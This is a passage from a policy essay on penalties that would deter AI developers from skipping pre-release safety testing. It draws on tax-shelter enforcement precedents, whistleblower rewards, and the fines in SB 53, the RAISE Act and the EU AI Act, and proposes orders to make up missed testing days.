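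A named executive could also sign a statement before each model goes into use, giving the tested version, the number of counted days and any reading the company had to report. Since 2009, Britain has required a senior accounting officer at each large company to certify its tax accounting arrangements, with a personal penalty of £5,000 for failures. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Even that penalty is hard to impose. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the law, was acquitted in 2005 despite a very large accounting fraud there.

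A signature is probably more useful for making someone ask questions before the release. An executive who must state that testers had the final version for 20 days will want to see the access logs. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly independent audit to check whether a large developer had followed its framework, and would bar auditors with a financial interest in the company (House of Representatives). But a yearly audit would find many breaches only after the model's successor had been released.

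### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a scheme while the company is still planning it. Since 2006 the IRS has had to pay whistleblowers between 15 and 30% of what it collects in large cases that rely on their information. In fiscal year 2024 it paid about $120 million on about $475 million collected. These awards have taken more than ten years on average, partly because the IRS must first finish its case and collect the money. Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies whose employees had made allegations became less aggressive about tax for at least two years afterwards, although any publicity or investigation that followed may explain some of the change.

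SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway (AGORA). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed that post-training had continued during the testing period might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators also removed contractors from the bill, so the protections exclude many of the outside testers most likely to notice idle days.

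An award of 30% of SB 53's maximum $1 million fine would be $300,000, which may be too little to persuade a researcher to risk a career and valuable shares. An AI law could instead fund fixed awards through a levy on developers. It could also require payment as soon as the regulator confirmed the information, and larger awards for reports made before the model went into use.

### What three weeks are worth

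In 1998 a tax partner at the accounting firm KPMG advised against registering a tax shelter with the IRS. According to the partner's memo, an average deal would earn the firm $360,000 in fees, and the maximum penalty for not registering was $31,000. A US Senate investigation later published the memo. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million.

Congress raised the penalties in 2004, and advisers who fail to disclose a listed transaction can now lose at least half of their income from it. Since 2017, British advisers who enable an abusive scheme that HMRC defeats can owe a penalty equal to their whole fee. Similar penalties would help deter outside firms from certifying idle days as testing. They would do less to deter developers, which can design most schemes with their own lawyers and engineers.

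The maximum fines in the American AI laws are very low compared with the companies' revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

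| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million or $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. That is about $55 million a day, so a company of that size would earn SB 53's maximum fine in under half an hour. If it skipped three weeks of testing and the earlier release raised its revenue by 5% during those weeks, it would gain about $58 million in revenue, not counting any lead in research. With a one in four chance of being caught, it would have to face a fine above about $230 million for skipping the tests to be unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine is higher than that,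 though a regulator may impose much less. The EU also bases that maximum on the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a fast-growing company.

The blog post on GPT-5.3-Codex reached the same conclusion by intuition. If fines were the only concern, its author wouldn't have delayed the model "by even a day" to avoid paying millions. Companies also care about their reputation and lawsuits, which this calculation leaves out.

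Legislators had considered much larger amounts. California reduced the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, and New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal penalties that would be based on global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz).

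Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. In February the office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. It sued OpenAI on 15 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. An injunction under those laws could restrict what OpenAI does, which a capped fine cannot.

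The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The suit came about four months after the attack, and no court has yet tested these claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

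### Making up the missing days

A developer that skips testing mainly gains time, so the most direct penalty is to take that time back. The model anti-avoidance clause would stop the company with the 1 March checkpoint from using its AI model until testers had completed the missing 55 days.

The EU has the closest existing power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations and restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company that ignores such a measure or refuses access to the model (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). But restricting access to the EU market would not stop a company in San Francisco from using the model in its own research.

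Ordering a developer to make up the missing days is not enough to deter it if it thinks it may escape detection. A developer that skips 55 days with an even chance of being caught would lose only 27.5 days on average. The order would have to last about 110 days to cancel the expected gain. A law could require twice the missing days if the developer concealed the arrangement and only the missing days if it reported the arrangement in advance. Tax law similarly imposes higher penalties for undisclosed schemes.

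Stopping a model that hospitals or businesses depend on could also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Unless the model appeared dangerous, the regulator could let existing customers keep using it while barring the developer from using it in research or selling it to new customers. The developer should get a hearing within days, because it could not recover the time it would lose to a wrongful order.

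A company loses little from an order to stop using a model it has already replaced. The law should therefore let the regulator add the testing days that model missed to its successor's testing period.
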